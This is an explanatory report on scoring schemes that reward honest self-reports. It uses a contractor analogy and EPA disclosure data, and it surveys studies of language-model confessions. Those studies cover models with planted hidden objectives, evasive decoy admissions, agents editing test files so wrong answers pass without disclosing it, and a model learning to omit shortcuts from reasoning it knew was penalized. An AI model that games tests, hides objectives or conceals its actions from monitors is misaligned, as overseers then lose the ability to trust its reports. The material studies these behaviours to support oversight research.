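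People can also coordinate without conspiring. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade an essay by its length or spelling mistakes. These are easy to see, so two lazy students will agree without having read the argument. The contractor and the caretaker could likewise each report only what any visitor would notice. Gao and colleagues prove that no method can rule this out if it relies only on the reports and has no prior knowledge of how the reporters' observations are related. If careful work takes any effort, there will always be circumstances in which everybody earns more by reporting the superficial facts. In some experiments people reported honestly, but in another they colluded on uninformative reports.

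### Random audits

The owner can avoid relying on a second reporter by inspecting some buildings at random. The owner then pays the contractor a fixed amount for each uninspected building and, for each inspected one, an amount that depends on how well the letter matches the inspector's findings.

Suppose the contractor would spend 60 euros going through its records. If an audit follows, a careful report earns 300 euros more on average than a superficial one. With an audit probability of *p*, the careful report is worth the trouble when

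300*p* > 60,

so the owner has to audit just over 20 percent of reports. This doesn't depend on what the caretaker writes.

One might expect peer prediction to reduce the number of audits. Suppose the owner pays 40 euros for agreement with the caretaker whenever there is no audit. If the caretaker reports only superficial facts, a contractor that writes a careful report loses the 40 euros. The careful report now pays only when

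300*p* − 60 > 40(1 − *p*),

which requires audits of more than 29 percent. At rates between 20 and 29 percent, both would do better if both were careful, but neither gains by being the first to change. Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the general-purpose peer-prediction methods they examined, making honesty the best outcome for everyone takes at least as many audits as using audits alone. Audits alone also give the stronger guarantee, because each person does best to be honest whatever the others do.

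*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the theorem assumes much of its conclusion. The theorem covers only methods that reward superficial agreement at least as well as honest agreement, so adding them to audits predictably doesn't help. The paper accepts that the theorem's criticism of these methods may be strong in practice, because signals that take little effort to obtain are common. Researchers have since designed methods to resist such signals. One assumes that a careful reporter also knows whatever a careless one would notice, which lets it separate deeper information from superficial information. A careful contractor probably does know what a visitor would see, but the method doesn't stop two informed people from agreeing on a lie.

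Random audits also provide the inspector's accounts, which the textual scoring rules use as references and as the source of the list of points and the base rates. The owner should calculate base rates only from buildings it chose at random, because inspections prompted by complaints would make breaches look more common than they are. The contractor must send its letters before it learns which buildings the owner will choose.

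An audit can still miss a well-hidden breach, and a contractor whose report matches an incomplete inspection will get full marks. The owner can estimate how much its inspectors miss by testing them on seeded faults, which it plants or already knows about.

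## Self-reports by language models

Researchers who study confessions by language models can train or instruct a model to have a hidden goal or habit, question it, and compare its answers with what they planted. They can also put the same questions to a model without that goal or habit to measure how often it confesses falsely.

An experiment's usefulness to someone designing a reward scheme depends on how the researchers got the model to report. In some experiments, they only gave instructions or asked questions. In others, they trained the model on examples of honest reports. A few studied training by reward, which is the method closest to paying a contractor for a confession. In this method, a program scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common.

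### Innocent models that confess when asked

Some models confess to habits they were not trained to have. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) measured this in *Did you lie?*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They had trained several models to have hidden habits, and wrote 40 questions about each of four habits: inventing citations in answers about AI safety, steering people away from harming animals, overpraising the work of researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and exaggerating the model's own abilities. They then asked three ordinary models without these habits the same questions.

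| Habit | False confessions by Llama 3.3 70B (of 40) | By Qwen 3.5 27B | By Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing citations | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Protecting animals | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Overpraising | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-promotion | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Meta's Llama model falsely confessed on 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions, and the two Qwen models from Alibaba did so on 0 to 2.5 percent. Any ordinary model may occasionally invent a citation, so a few of Llama's confessions may be partly true.

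Suppose five of 100 models have a habit and always admit it. If the other 95 falsely confess 20 percent of the time, there will be 19 false confessions, and about one confession in five will be true. If they falsely confess 2.5 percent of the time, about two in three will be true.

Llama's answers also depended on the wording. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to the ordinary model and to a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers. Both said they had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". On 11 of the questions, an honest answer from the trained version would have been an admission. It made the admission on three of them, and the ordinary model did so on four.

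Another 11 questions were about deliberately doing badly on tests. A model trained to do this gave the incriminating answer to ten of them, including that it was trained to attack humanity, but only three of those admissions were true. Its recall was 100 percent and its precision was 30 percent, only slightly above the 27 percent it would have had by confessing to all 11. The ordinary Llama model falsely admitted three, a smaller Llama model falsely admitted six, and three models from Google and OpenAI admitted none.

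Cooney and colleagues attribute Llama's errors to poor introspection, meaning that the model doesn't know its own habits well enough to report them. The models also faced no penalty for a false admission. The question sets are small, but they are enough to show that an assessor can't interpret a model's "yes" without knowing how often a similar model without the habit also says "yes".

### A scale for how specific a report is

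A grader that only counts admissions will also count vacuous ones. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asks a model whether its last response contained inaccuracies or left out key facts. A second model then sorts the reply into "confession", "no confession" or "other", which covers refusals and replies that don't take a position. This usefully separates refusals from denials, but "I left out some key facts" counts as a confession even though it names no fact.

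Gomez (2026) used a finer scale in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* to grade reports from AI agents that were solving programming problems with defective tests. A grading model first decided whether a report described the defect that an independent audit had confirmed. If it did, the grader assigned the report one of three levels.

| Level | What the report conveys | What the contractor might write |
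|---|---|---|
| Vague unease | Something is wrong, but not what | "There may have been a problem with the alarm tests." |
| Specific mechanism | What is wrong | "We signed for alarm tests that nobody carried out." |
| Complete diagnosis with fix | What is wrong and what should happen instead | "We signed for alarm tests that nobody carried out. Nobody should sign until the test is done." |

The office building's owner would need to change the top level of the scoring scale, because the contract already states what the contractor should have done. The owner could instead give full credit only if the admission identifies the months, people and records involved, and should give no credit at the lowest level.

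### Reporting a faulty task and reporting one's own wrong

Gomez ran eight models on nine programming contest problems. The tests rejected some valid answers or contained wrong ones, so an agent could solve a problem correctly and still fail. In 720 of the runs, the agent had a tool to report issues to a human reviewer. The tool's form had fields for the type of issue, an assessment, the approaches the agent had tried and a recommendation. The agents filed 154 reports and named the real defect in 153. About 93 percent of those 153 reached the top level of the scale.

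These reports concern defects in the task that somebody else had caused, and reporting a defect also explained why the agent's own solution was failing, so the reports are not confessions. Gomez did not reward the reports or train the models to make them. The agents had only instructions, which described raising an issue as "always preferable to gaming the tests".

The accuracy is also less impressive because all nine problems had defective tests, so no agent could raise a false alarm about sound ones. Gomez ran nine other problems with sound tests, but the agents had no reporting tool for those. On six of the nine defective problems, the tests accepted only one of several correct answers, so an agent that made this complaint every time would often have been right.

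Agents were much less forthcoming about their own actions. In 95 runs, an agent edited the test files, which Gomez counts as cheating even when the agent's solution was correct, and in three of those runs the agent disclosed the edit in its submitted answer. In ten runs the edit let a wrong answer pass, and no agent disclosed that. Nobody asked the agents whether they had edited anything, so these figures show only what they volunteered. Two of Google's Gemini models made 85 of the 95 edits, so the result may not apply to other models. Even so, an assessor shouldn't assume that a model that reports precisely on a task will be as precise about itself.

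The experiment shows that a separate place to report makes a difference. Many agents noticed a problem with the tests but didn't mention it where a reviewer would look. They complained about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 797 of the 1,800 runs, but mentioned a problem in the submitted answer in only 213. Agents filed a report in 16 percent of runs when they had the reporting tool, and in 26 percent when they had both the tool and a written policy against cheating.

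### Training by example, with as many denials as admissions

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors and then tested whether it would also admit to a hidden objective. They used 385 school-level questions, each of which appears in two training examples. In one, the model answers correctly, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model says yes. In the other, the model answers incorrectly and then admits that it was wrong. This gives 770 examples, half admissions of error and half correct denials.

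The balance matters because a model learns the simplest habit that fits its examples. If every example ended in an admission, the model could fit them all by saying its answer was false without considering the answer, which would train it to make blanket confessions. With equal halves, a model that always admits or always denies is wrong 385 times. Using each question in both halves also keeps the model from learning to associate certain subjects with admissions.

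Li, Phuong and Tan did not report a version trained only on errors, so it is unknown how much the balance contributes. When they reversed a random 10 percent of the final yes and no answers, the training had less effect on later questions about hidden objectives. Mistakes are therefore a concern when a language model grades confessions for training, because such judges often reward wording that adds no information.

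After the training, the researchers tested the model by putting a hidden objective in its instructions in half the cases and telling it to keep the objective secret. They later asked the model in every case whether it had a hidden objective. The trained model's answers had an F1 score of 0.98, with false admissions in 0 to 1 percent of the cases that had no hidden objective. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one and scored 0.

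A blanket confession would have scored 0.67 on this test, because the model was guilty in half the cases, so 0.98 is a real improvement on that too. But if only one model in a thousand had a hidden objective and 1 percent of the others falsely admitted to one, about ten of every eleven admissions would be false.

The model was also reporting its instructions rather than its conduct. It completed the hidden objective in 45 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the task, but the test counted an admission as true whenever the instructions contained the objective. An admission could therefore be counted as true even if the model had not completed the objective in that run.

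### A near-perfect yes and incomplete details

Li, Phuong and Tan divided each hidden objective into three details to see how much the model revealed. One objective was to favour a particular airline when booking flights. Its details were that the model favoured one airline, which airline it was, and that this airline's flights cost more. The researchers questioned the model ten times about each run and counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least half of the attempts.

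On this measure, the trained model revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the objective, while the original model revealed none. So a model that almost always admitted having a secret could still leave out most of the details the assessor needed. In one conversation it said it wanted to increase bookings "on a designated airline", which was credited with one of three details. In others it admitted that it had a secret objective but refused to describe it. The first admission is evasive and the others are vacuous, but all of them count in full towards the F1 score.

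The form of the questions affected the answers. The researchers got the most detail by first asking the model to choose between two statements, one admitting a secret objective and one denying it, and then asking it to elaborate. When they asked an open question instead, the model denied or refused more often. Questions about harm also worked badly, with F1 scores of 0.32 and 0.55, partly because some objectives, such as booking expensive flights, were undesirable without being clearly harmful. An assessor will probably learn more by asking what the reporter did than by asking whether it was harmful.

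In a further test, the researchers gave the model an easy way to be evasive by adding an innocent decoy objective to its instructions. If the model let slip that it had a second objective, it could mention the decoy instead of the real one. For three of the four real objectives, the trained model revealed as much as before. It mentioned the decoy in 10 to 32 percent of the conversations.

Forcing a model to confess worked less well when there was a decoy. Li, Phuong and Tan wrote the start of Claude Sonnet 4's answer, which said that it had a secret objective, and the model had to continue from there. They had not trained the model. Without a decoy, it revealed every detail. With one, the share of details it revealed fell by 40 to 48 percent for three of the four objectives, and it mentioned the decoy in nearly every conversation. A reporter that has to admit something will often admit something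 harmless if it can.

Two variations on the training suggest why it worked. In the first, the researchers placed wrong answers in the conversation and trained the model to admit they were wrong, but not to produce them. The model then revealed no details of any hidden objective. In the second, the researchers used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained the model to correctly call its own answer false, but much of the benefit returned when they trained it to stand by the wrong answer it believed.

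Examples that require a model to admit things it has no reason to believe may teach it to repeat the assessor's opinion. Proper scoring rules rest on similar reasoning, since they reward a reporter for stating what it believes.

These results have limits. The objectives were in the model's instructions, and an objective acquired through training might be harder for a model to describe. The training also reduced how often the model followed system instructions over conflicting user requests, from 72 to 61 percent of cases, so some of its candour may come from ignoring the order to keep quiet. Finally, the training changed what the model reported but did not make it less successful at pursuing its hidden objectives.

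### Training that leads to too many admissions

Training by example can also make a model admit too much. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) added a small set of weights to a model and switched them on only after it had answered. The model then reviewed its answer and ended the review with a pass or a fail. They trained the added weights on reviews written by a stronger model. They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit fictional preferences in the program that scored it, and to deny doing so.

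The table gives results for two versions of the method and for an ordinary Llama model that reviewed the same answers. The last two columns give the precision of each reviewer's fail verdicts when half the answers are bad, as in the test, and when 5 percent are.

| Reviewer | Bad answers reported | Clean answers wrongly reported | Precision, half bad | Precision, 5% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 46.1% | 1.7% | 96% | 59% |
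| Best trained version | 96.6% | 4.7% | 95% | 52% |
| Over-admitting version | 96.6% | 22.0% | 81% | 19% |

The two trained versions have the same recall, so an assessor who measured only recall would rate them equally. Yet when 5 percent of answers are bad, four in five of the second version's admissions are false. The extra weights in this version were switched off while it processed the answer under review, so the method takes less compute to run. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once, tried two to four wordings of the question on each and reported the best, so chance may explain part of the difference.

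The ordinary Llama model wrongly reported only 1.7 percent of clean answers here, but it falsely confessed on up to 20 percent of Cooney and colleagues' questions about its habits. The tests are too different to compare directly, but the gap would be expected if a model judges an answer in front of it better than it judges its general character.

False confessions can also be detailed. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes student models that learned from a teacher model's outputs. The experiment involved an implanted quirk for 14 of the students, and how often they confessed varied greatly with the quirk and the question. A control student with a harmless teacher and no quirk still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession about maximizing engagement and data, and most of its details followed from the question.

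A language model can invent checkable details with almost no effort and may not detect that they are false, which makes demanding such details a weaker defence against padding. Requiring them still gives the assessor something to check, but a detailed confession from a model is not by itself better evidence than a short one.

### When the reward ignores admissions

OpenAI's confession training (December 2025) is the only method here that rewards confessions directly. As Dietz and colleagues describe it, the model writes a separate confession after its main answer, and the training rewards the confession's honesty independently of how well the model did the task.

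Most training by reward scores only how well a model does the task. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied what this does to a model that already admits its failures. The task was to combine four numbers in a calculation that reaches a target, so a program could check every answer. They first used examples to teach a small Qwen model to report failed attempts, and then rewarded it only for correct answers. They repeated the second stage 20 times.

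The 20 models were similarly good at the task, solving between 34 and 49 percent of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. They presented a wrong answer as correct in 9 to 28 percent of all failures. In the other failures they did not admit, they said nothing about the result.

Very small differences in training were enough to make admission rates vary widely. In one test, the researchers changed only how the computer divided each batch of examples, which alters the rounding of numbers but not the mathematics. Admission rates still ranged from 19 to 85 percent across six runs. Rates for larger models also varied widely, although their success at the task varied more too.

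This kind of training works against admissions of failure because they appear only in failed attempts, which the training makes less common. Feng and colleagues found that the training signal pushed in this direction in all 517 groups of attempts where it could apply. When they shielded the admissions from it in three pairs of runs, the admission rate rose by 19 percentage points on average. Yet without any shielding, the average rate over the 20 main runs fell only from 68 to 63 percent, and half of the runs ended above the starting rate. For an assessor, the larger problem is that a good result from one training run is weak evidence about the next.

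Another experiment suggests that the cause is the lack of a rule. The researchers taught a model to say "Thanks for the question" in some of its examples, but nothing in the examples indicated when to say it. After training by reward, the phrase appeared in 0 to 90 percent of answers. When they instead taught it to use the phrase only after a certain marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A model might keep reporting failures more reliably if its examples showed just as clearly when to report them.

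In the models' training examples, a paragraph break came before each report of failure. When the researchers inserted this break after a failed attempt, the models admitted failure more often and more consistently. Adding a message that the attempt was wrong did not further improve consistency, but supplying the first few words of a report had a larger effect. Other tasks had a different weak point, so an assessor can't assume that the same method will work everywhere.

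Feng and colleagues also made the admission rate more consistent by penalizing a model for drifting from its original behavior on failed attempts. The small models then succeeded at the task somewhat less often, while a larger model solved slightly more problems.

### When the reward penalizes openness

Training can also penalize a model for mentioning what it did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts extended to the model's written reasoning, so the model could lower its penalty by not mentioning them. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share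 of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If those features track the number of shortcuts, a model that took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and left 112 unmentioned would have taken 1,260 by the end and left about 459 unmentioned. An assessor who counted mentions would have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

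The model wrote the penalized reasoning while working, and nobody had asked it to confess. But the incentive is the same as in a scheme that penalizes admissions more than silence. The building's owner would create this incentive by fining the contractor for every breach its monthly letter mentions and never checking for breaches the letter omits.

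## Testing a scheme and recognizing when it is being gamed

If an owner fines a contractor for every breach it reports and never looks for others, the contractor does best by reporting none. The owner could discover this in an afternoon by writing a few sample reports and working out what each would earn. This test is worth doing before launch, because contractors will make the same calculation once money depends on it.

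### Six reports on the same facts

The owner needs a case in which it already knows all the facts, such as a past year at a building that inspectors examined thoroughly. It then writes six reports about that year:

- The silent report leaves the form blank.
- The vacuous report says that mistakes were made.
- The trivial report admits the late log and denies everything else.
- The partial report admits half of the breaches and denies the rest.
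- The blanket report admits breaching all 20 duties.
- The accurate report admits every breach and nothing else.

The partial report should leave out something serious and hard to find, such as the false signatures for alarm tests, because a real contractor would probably do the same.

The accurate report has to earn more than any other, by enough to cover the cost of writing it. Suppose a contractor spends 60 euros going through its records to write an accurate report, while the other five reports take almost no effort. The table gives the points for each report under the V-shaped rule, assuming a base rate of 20 percent.

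| Report | 2 of 20 duties breached | 4 breached | 10 breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Vacuous | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Trivial | 12.25 | 11 | 7.25 |
| Partial | 12.25 | 12 | 11.25 |
| Blanket | 8.75 | 10 | 13.75 |
| Accurate | 13.25 | 14 | 16.25 |
| Accurate report's lead over the next best | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

The accurate report always scores highest, but with two breaches it leads by only one point, so a point has to be worth more than 60 euros. At 40 euros a point, the scheme would pass the test with four breaches and fail it with two. As breaches become more common, the report with the next-highest score also changes from the partial one to the blanket one, so an owner who tested only one base rate could miss a weakness.

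These scores assume that the owner eventually discovers every breach. Suppose instead that there are four breaches and the inspector would miss the false signatures and the unreported injury unless the contractor admitted them. The partial report then gets credit for two untrue denials, which raises its score from 12 to 13.25. The accurate report now leads by 0.75 points, so a point has to be worth more than 80 euros. The owner should therefore run the test assuming only the inspections it can afford.

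The test also needs a reporter who is unsure of some facts. Under the V-shaped rule, a contractor with a 25 percent suspicion gains only 0.03 points on average by admitting it instead of leaving the entry blank. At 60 euros a point, that is about two euros, too little to persuade anyone to write a useful explanation. The owner would have to reward explained suspicions separately to get them.

When a bad report earns too much, the owner can tell from its type which setting to change.

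| Problem report | What the test requires | What to change if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The accurate report beats it by more than the cost of the work | Raise the reward for true admissions, or inspect more often |
| Vacuous | It earns no more than silence | Give no credit or immunity unless the report names a duty, an act and a period |
| Trivial | It earns less than a report that also admits a serious breach | Give serious duties more weight |
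| Partial | The accurate report beats it by more than the cost of the extra work | Raise the charge for omissions, or inspect more of the duties the reporter denies breaching |
| Blanket | The accurate report beats it by more than the cost of the work at every likely base rate | Raise the charge for false admissions, or assume a higher base rate |
| Honest but unsure | It earns no less than silence | Lower the charge for false admissions, or accept explained suspicions |

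A change that fixes one report can spoil another, so the owner has to score all of them again after each change.

When a person or a language model grades the reports, the owner should run several wordings of each report through the same grader, since the tests of text measures found that judges often reward rewording. Someone other than the designer should probably write these wordings. For example, the owner could offer a colleague 100 euros for a vague letter that scores higher than the accurate one.

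### Measuring omissions with seeded faults

Once the scheme is running, the owner no longer knows all the facts, so it can't see directly what reports leave out. It can estimate the omissions using seeded faults, which are faults it planted or already knows about. For example, it could mark the old filters with ink to see which ones the contractor replaced, or read the alarm panel's log without telling the contractor.

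Suppose the owner knows of ten breaches in this way and the contractor admits six of them. The estimated recall is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 31 to 83 percent. If the contractor admitted 60 of 100, the interval would be about 50 to 69 percent. Ten seeded breaches are enough to distinguish a contractor that admits nearly everything from one that admits almost nothing, but not to show whether a change in the rewards raised recall from 50 to 60 percent.

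The owner can also use the estimate to work out how many breaches it hasn't heard about. If the contractor admitted 12 other breaches that inspectors confirmed, a recall of 60 percent implies about 20 in total, so about eight are unreported. At the ends of the interval, the total would be about 14 or 38.

The estimate is badly wrong if the contractor recognizes some of the seeded faults. Suppose it spots five of the ten and admits all five, but admits only one in five of everything else. It will admit six of the ten seeded faults, and the owner will again estimate a recall of 60 percent when the true figure for real breaches is 20 percent. The owner can tell contractors that it uses seeded faults, but it must keep them indistinguishable from ordinary ones and stop using any it has revealed.

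Seeded faults that are easier to notice than real ones also make recall look too high. Suppose the contractor admits 70 percent of skipped filter changes and 20 percent of false signatures. If eight of the ten seeded faults concern filters and two concern signatures, it will admit about six, for an apparent recall of 60 percent. But if eight in ten of its real breaches are false signatures and the rest are skipped filter changes, its true recall is 30 percent. The owner should therefore calculate recall separately for each kind of breach, which takes more seeded faults. Planting serious faults may also be dangerous, since an owner who disables a fire alarm to test the contractor puts the tenants at risk.

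The owner can check the seeded faults against random inspections. If the contractor admitted 60 percent of the seeded faults but only 20 percent of the breaches that random inspections uncover, the seeded ones are probably too easy to notice or recognize. A low admission rate doesn't prove dishonesty, because the contractor may not have noticed some faults. Seeded faults measure only how often the contractor fails to admit real faults, so the owner also needs to see how often the contractor admits breaching duties that the owner knows were kept.

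### What firms disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy

The EPA had no such measure of omissions in the 1990s, when firms used its Audit Policy mostly to disclose paperwork violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico found this pattern by classifying about 3,400 violations from the EPA's files on 137 disclosure cases and comparing them with 17,338 administrative cases and 1,053 court cases from ordinary enforcement.

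Failures to notify the authorities about hazardous chemicals, under one section of one law, made up 58 percent of the disclosed violations and almost none of the other violations. The most common violation in the administrative cases was discharging pollutants into water without authorisation, which firms hardly ever disclosed. Before any discount, the average fine per violation was 5,674 dollars in the disclosure cases, 17,800 in the administrative cases and 527,236 in the court cases. Even under the same law, disclosed violations usually carried lower fines. For example, the average fine under the hazardous waste law was 468 dollars for disclosed violations and 20,537 in the administrative cases.

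Three of the 137 cases account for 1,493 violations, so some of these figures depend on a few very large disclosures. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, more than 70 percent of the disclosure cases still concerned reporting. About half of the fines in the ordinary cases were missing from the records, but treating them as zero didn't change the conclusion.

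The comparison has a more basic limit. Inspectors look for serious pollution, so their findings don't show how common each kind of violation is.

Pfaff and Sanchirico consider several explanations for the difference. Firms may have disclosed minor violations to distract the EPA from major ones. Conversations with EPA staff about this were inconclusive. Inspecting disclosers less was not official policy, but some EPA programmes did reward good behavior. A simpler explanation is that the discount was too small to attract firms, but that alone doesn't explain why they disclosed so few serious violations.

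The way the EPA calculates the discount might account for it. The policy waives only the gravity part of a fine, so a firm still pays whatever it gained from the violation. Let *F* be the whole fine, *x* the share of it that is for gravity, and *p* the probability that the EPA would find the violation anyway. Disclosure costs *F*(1 − *x*) and silence costs *pF* on average, so disclosure is cheaper when

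*x* > 1 − *p*.

A firm gains little by failing to file a form, so nearly all of the fine is for gravity. When the telephone company GTE failed to report batteries, the gravity part of its fine was 2.38 million dollars, or 98 percent, and the rest was 52,264 dollars. GTE would expect to save money by disclosing if it thought the chance of detection was more than about 2 percent. A factory that avoids buying pollution controls gains much more from its violation, so the policy waives a smaller share of its fine.

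The six-report test would reveal this problem. Suppose a firm has a missing form that carries a fine of 100,000 dollars, 98 percent of it for gravity, and an illegal discharge that carries a fine of a million dollars, half of it for gravity. If each has a 20 percent chance of detection, silence costs the firm 220,000 dollars on average. Disclosing both costs 502,000 and disclosing only the form costs 202,000, so the firm does best with the partial report. Pfaff and Sanchirico had too little data to test this explanation properly. They knew the breakdown of the fine in only seven other disclosure cases, and in five of those the firm's gain was 2 percent of the fine or less.

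Besides the difficulty of finding leaks, firms have other innocent reasons for disclosing few emissions. Private plaintiffs can sue more easily over an emission than over a reporting failure that the firm has corrected. The EPA (2021) also explains in its guidance on the policy that a firm generally gets no discount for a violation it found through legally required monitoring. Facilities that discharge into water have to monitor their discharges, so most of the permit violations they find this way don't qualify.

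Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest an experiment to test whether firms were trying to distract the EPA. In some areas, the agency would convince firms that disclosing a violation has no effect on their chance of inspection. If minor disclosures then became less common in those areas, some firms had probably been using them to keep inspectors away.

### Later evaluations and the policy today

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies whose violations came to light in other ways. It found that companies tended to use the disclosure policy for violations of reporting requirements, and that large companies used it more than small ones. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure, which fits poorly with the theory that companies confess because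 they fear detection.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators moved enforcement away from firms that disclosed violations, so a firm had reason to expect that a disclosure would distract inspectors. But firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves also improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that most were not simply hiding something worse. An earlier working paper by Toffel and Short found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records and none among those with worse histories. An assessor should therefore be cautious about treating a disclosure from a repeat offender as a sign of reform.

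*Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* reports that the EPA had formally evaluated the policy only once by then, through a voluntary survey in 1999 of a few companies that had used it. The EPA promises not to ask routinely for firms' audit reports. This encourages firms to audit themselves, but it means officials usually can't compare what a firm found with what it disclosed.

The EPA did not always read even the disclosures it received. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* (2022) warned that the agency could not be sure of spotting crimes or imminent hazards among them. Five of the EPA's ten regional offices were not screening the category that includes most of the potentially serious violations, according to Thompson Hine's *Where Have All My Disclosed Violations Gone?*. Beveridge & Diamond's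 *EPA Increases Scrutiny of Self-Reporting Through the eDisclosure System* describes one disclosure of a hazardous release that had forced people nearby to evacuate. The EPA agreed to train its staff, write national guidance on screening and develop measures of how well the system works.

Use of the policy has been steady. The EPA received an average of about 540 electronic disclosures a year between 2016 and the inspector general's report. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* lists 538 disclosures and agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities. Like the totals the EPA publicised in the 1990s, these numbers don't show how much firms left out.

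The EPA now relies more heavily on self-reporting. *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (Pritzlaff, 2025), a memorandum issued in December, told staff to promote voluntary audits and self-reports. It also requires staff to get approval from the head of enforcement before negotiating for a third-party audit in a settlement, although such audits are one of the few independent checks on a firm's own account. Mondaq's *EPA Puts Compliance First* (2026) expects this approach to continue.

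It is disputed whether polluters are now less likely to be caught. The EPA counts over 14,000 inspections, record reviews and similar checks in fiscal 2025. *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden* (Bogardus, 2026) contrasts the agency's claim of record results with environmental groups' findings of a historic downturn in enforcement. If the risk has fallen, the discount formula predicts that firms will disclose even fewer violations that saved them money, and that paperwork violations will make up a larger share of disclosures.

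### Warning signs and how to check them

An assessor can watch for patterns in the reports themselves, but each of the four below can also have an innocent cause.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reports list more items, and inspectors confirm a smaller share | The reporter has started to mention weaker suspicions | Count how many items inspectors confirm per report |
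| Reports on different cases use identical wording | The same fault occurred at many sites, or the reporter uses a template | Compare details that should differ, and inspect some of the sites |
| Most admissions are in minor categories | Minor breaches are more common or easier to find | Compare the admissions with the results of random inspections |
| Other people find the serious faults | The reporter didn't know about them | Look for dated records of what the reporter knew |

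Suppose a contractor's reports grow from four items to twelve. If inspectors confirm three items both before and after, the extra eight are padding. If they now confirm six, the confirmed share still drops from 75 to 50 percent, but the owner learns of twice as many breaches. The owner should leave unchecked admissions out of the comparison, since a backlog like the one in Italy's bank reports would also reduce the number confirmed.

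GTE's disclosure is probably an example of innocent repetition. It covered batteries at 229 sites, and a company that misunderstands a rule will probably break it in the same way everywhere. Under the EPA's guidance, a firm that finds a violation at one site should also disclose probable violations at sites with the same equipment and operations. The dates and quantities should still differ from site to site. Copies of one language model may use the same phrases regardless of what they did, so the assessor should check whether a suspicious sentence also appears in reports on work known to be clean.

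When most admissions are minor, the owner can't interpret them without knowing how common minor breaches are among the same contractors. Ordinary enforcement records can't show this because inspectors choose where to look, as the EPA study shows. Suppose false signatures make up a fifth of the breaches found in random inspections but only 2 percent of admissions. Contractors are then either hiding the false signatures or failing to notice them. Hiding is more likely because site managers know what they signed, although head office may not have heard about it.

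The last sign can be misleading if the owner stops inspecting whatever the contractor admits, because inspectors will then find only unadmitted breaches, however honest the contractor is. The owner can avoid this by inspecting some duties at random, whether or not the contractor has admitted breaching them, and then checking what it reported. Suppose these inspections uncover five unrelated serious breaches and the contractor had admitted none. If it usually admitted 60 percent of such breaches, this would happen only about one time in a hundred. The owner still has to find out whether the contractor knew about the breaches. An email in which the site manager asks a colleague to sign for a test that never took place would show that it knew about that one.
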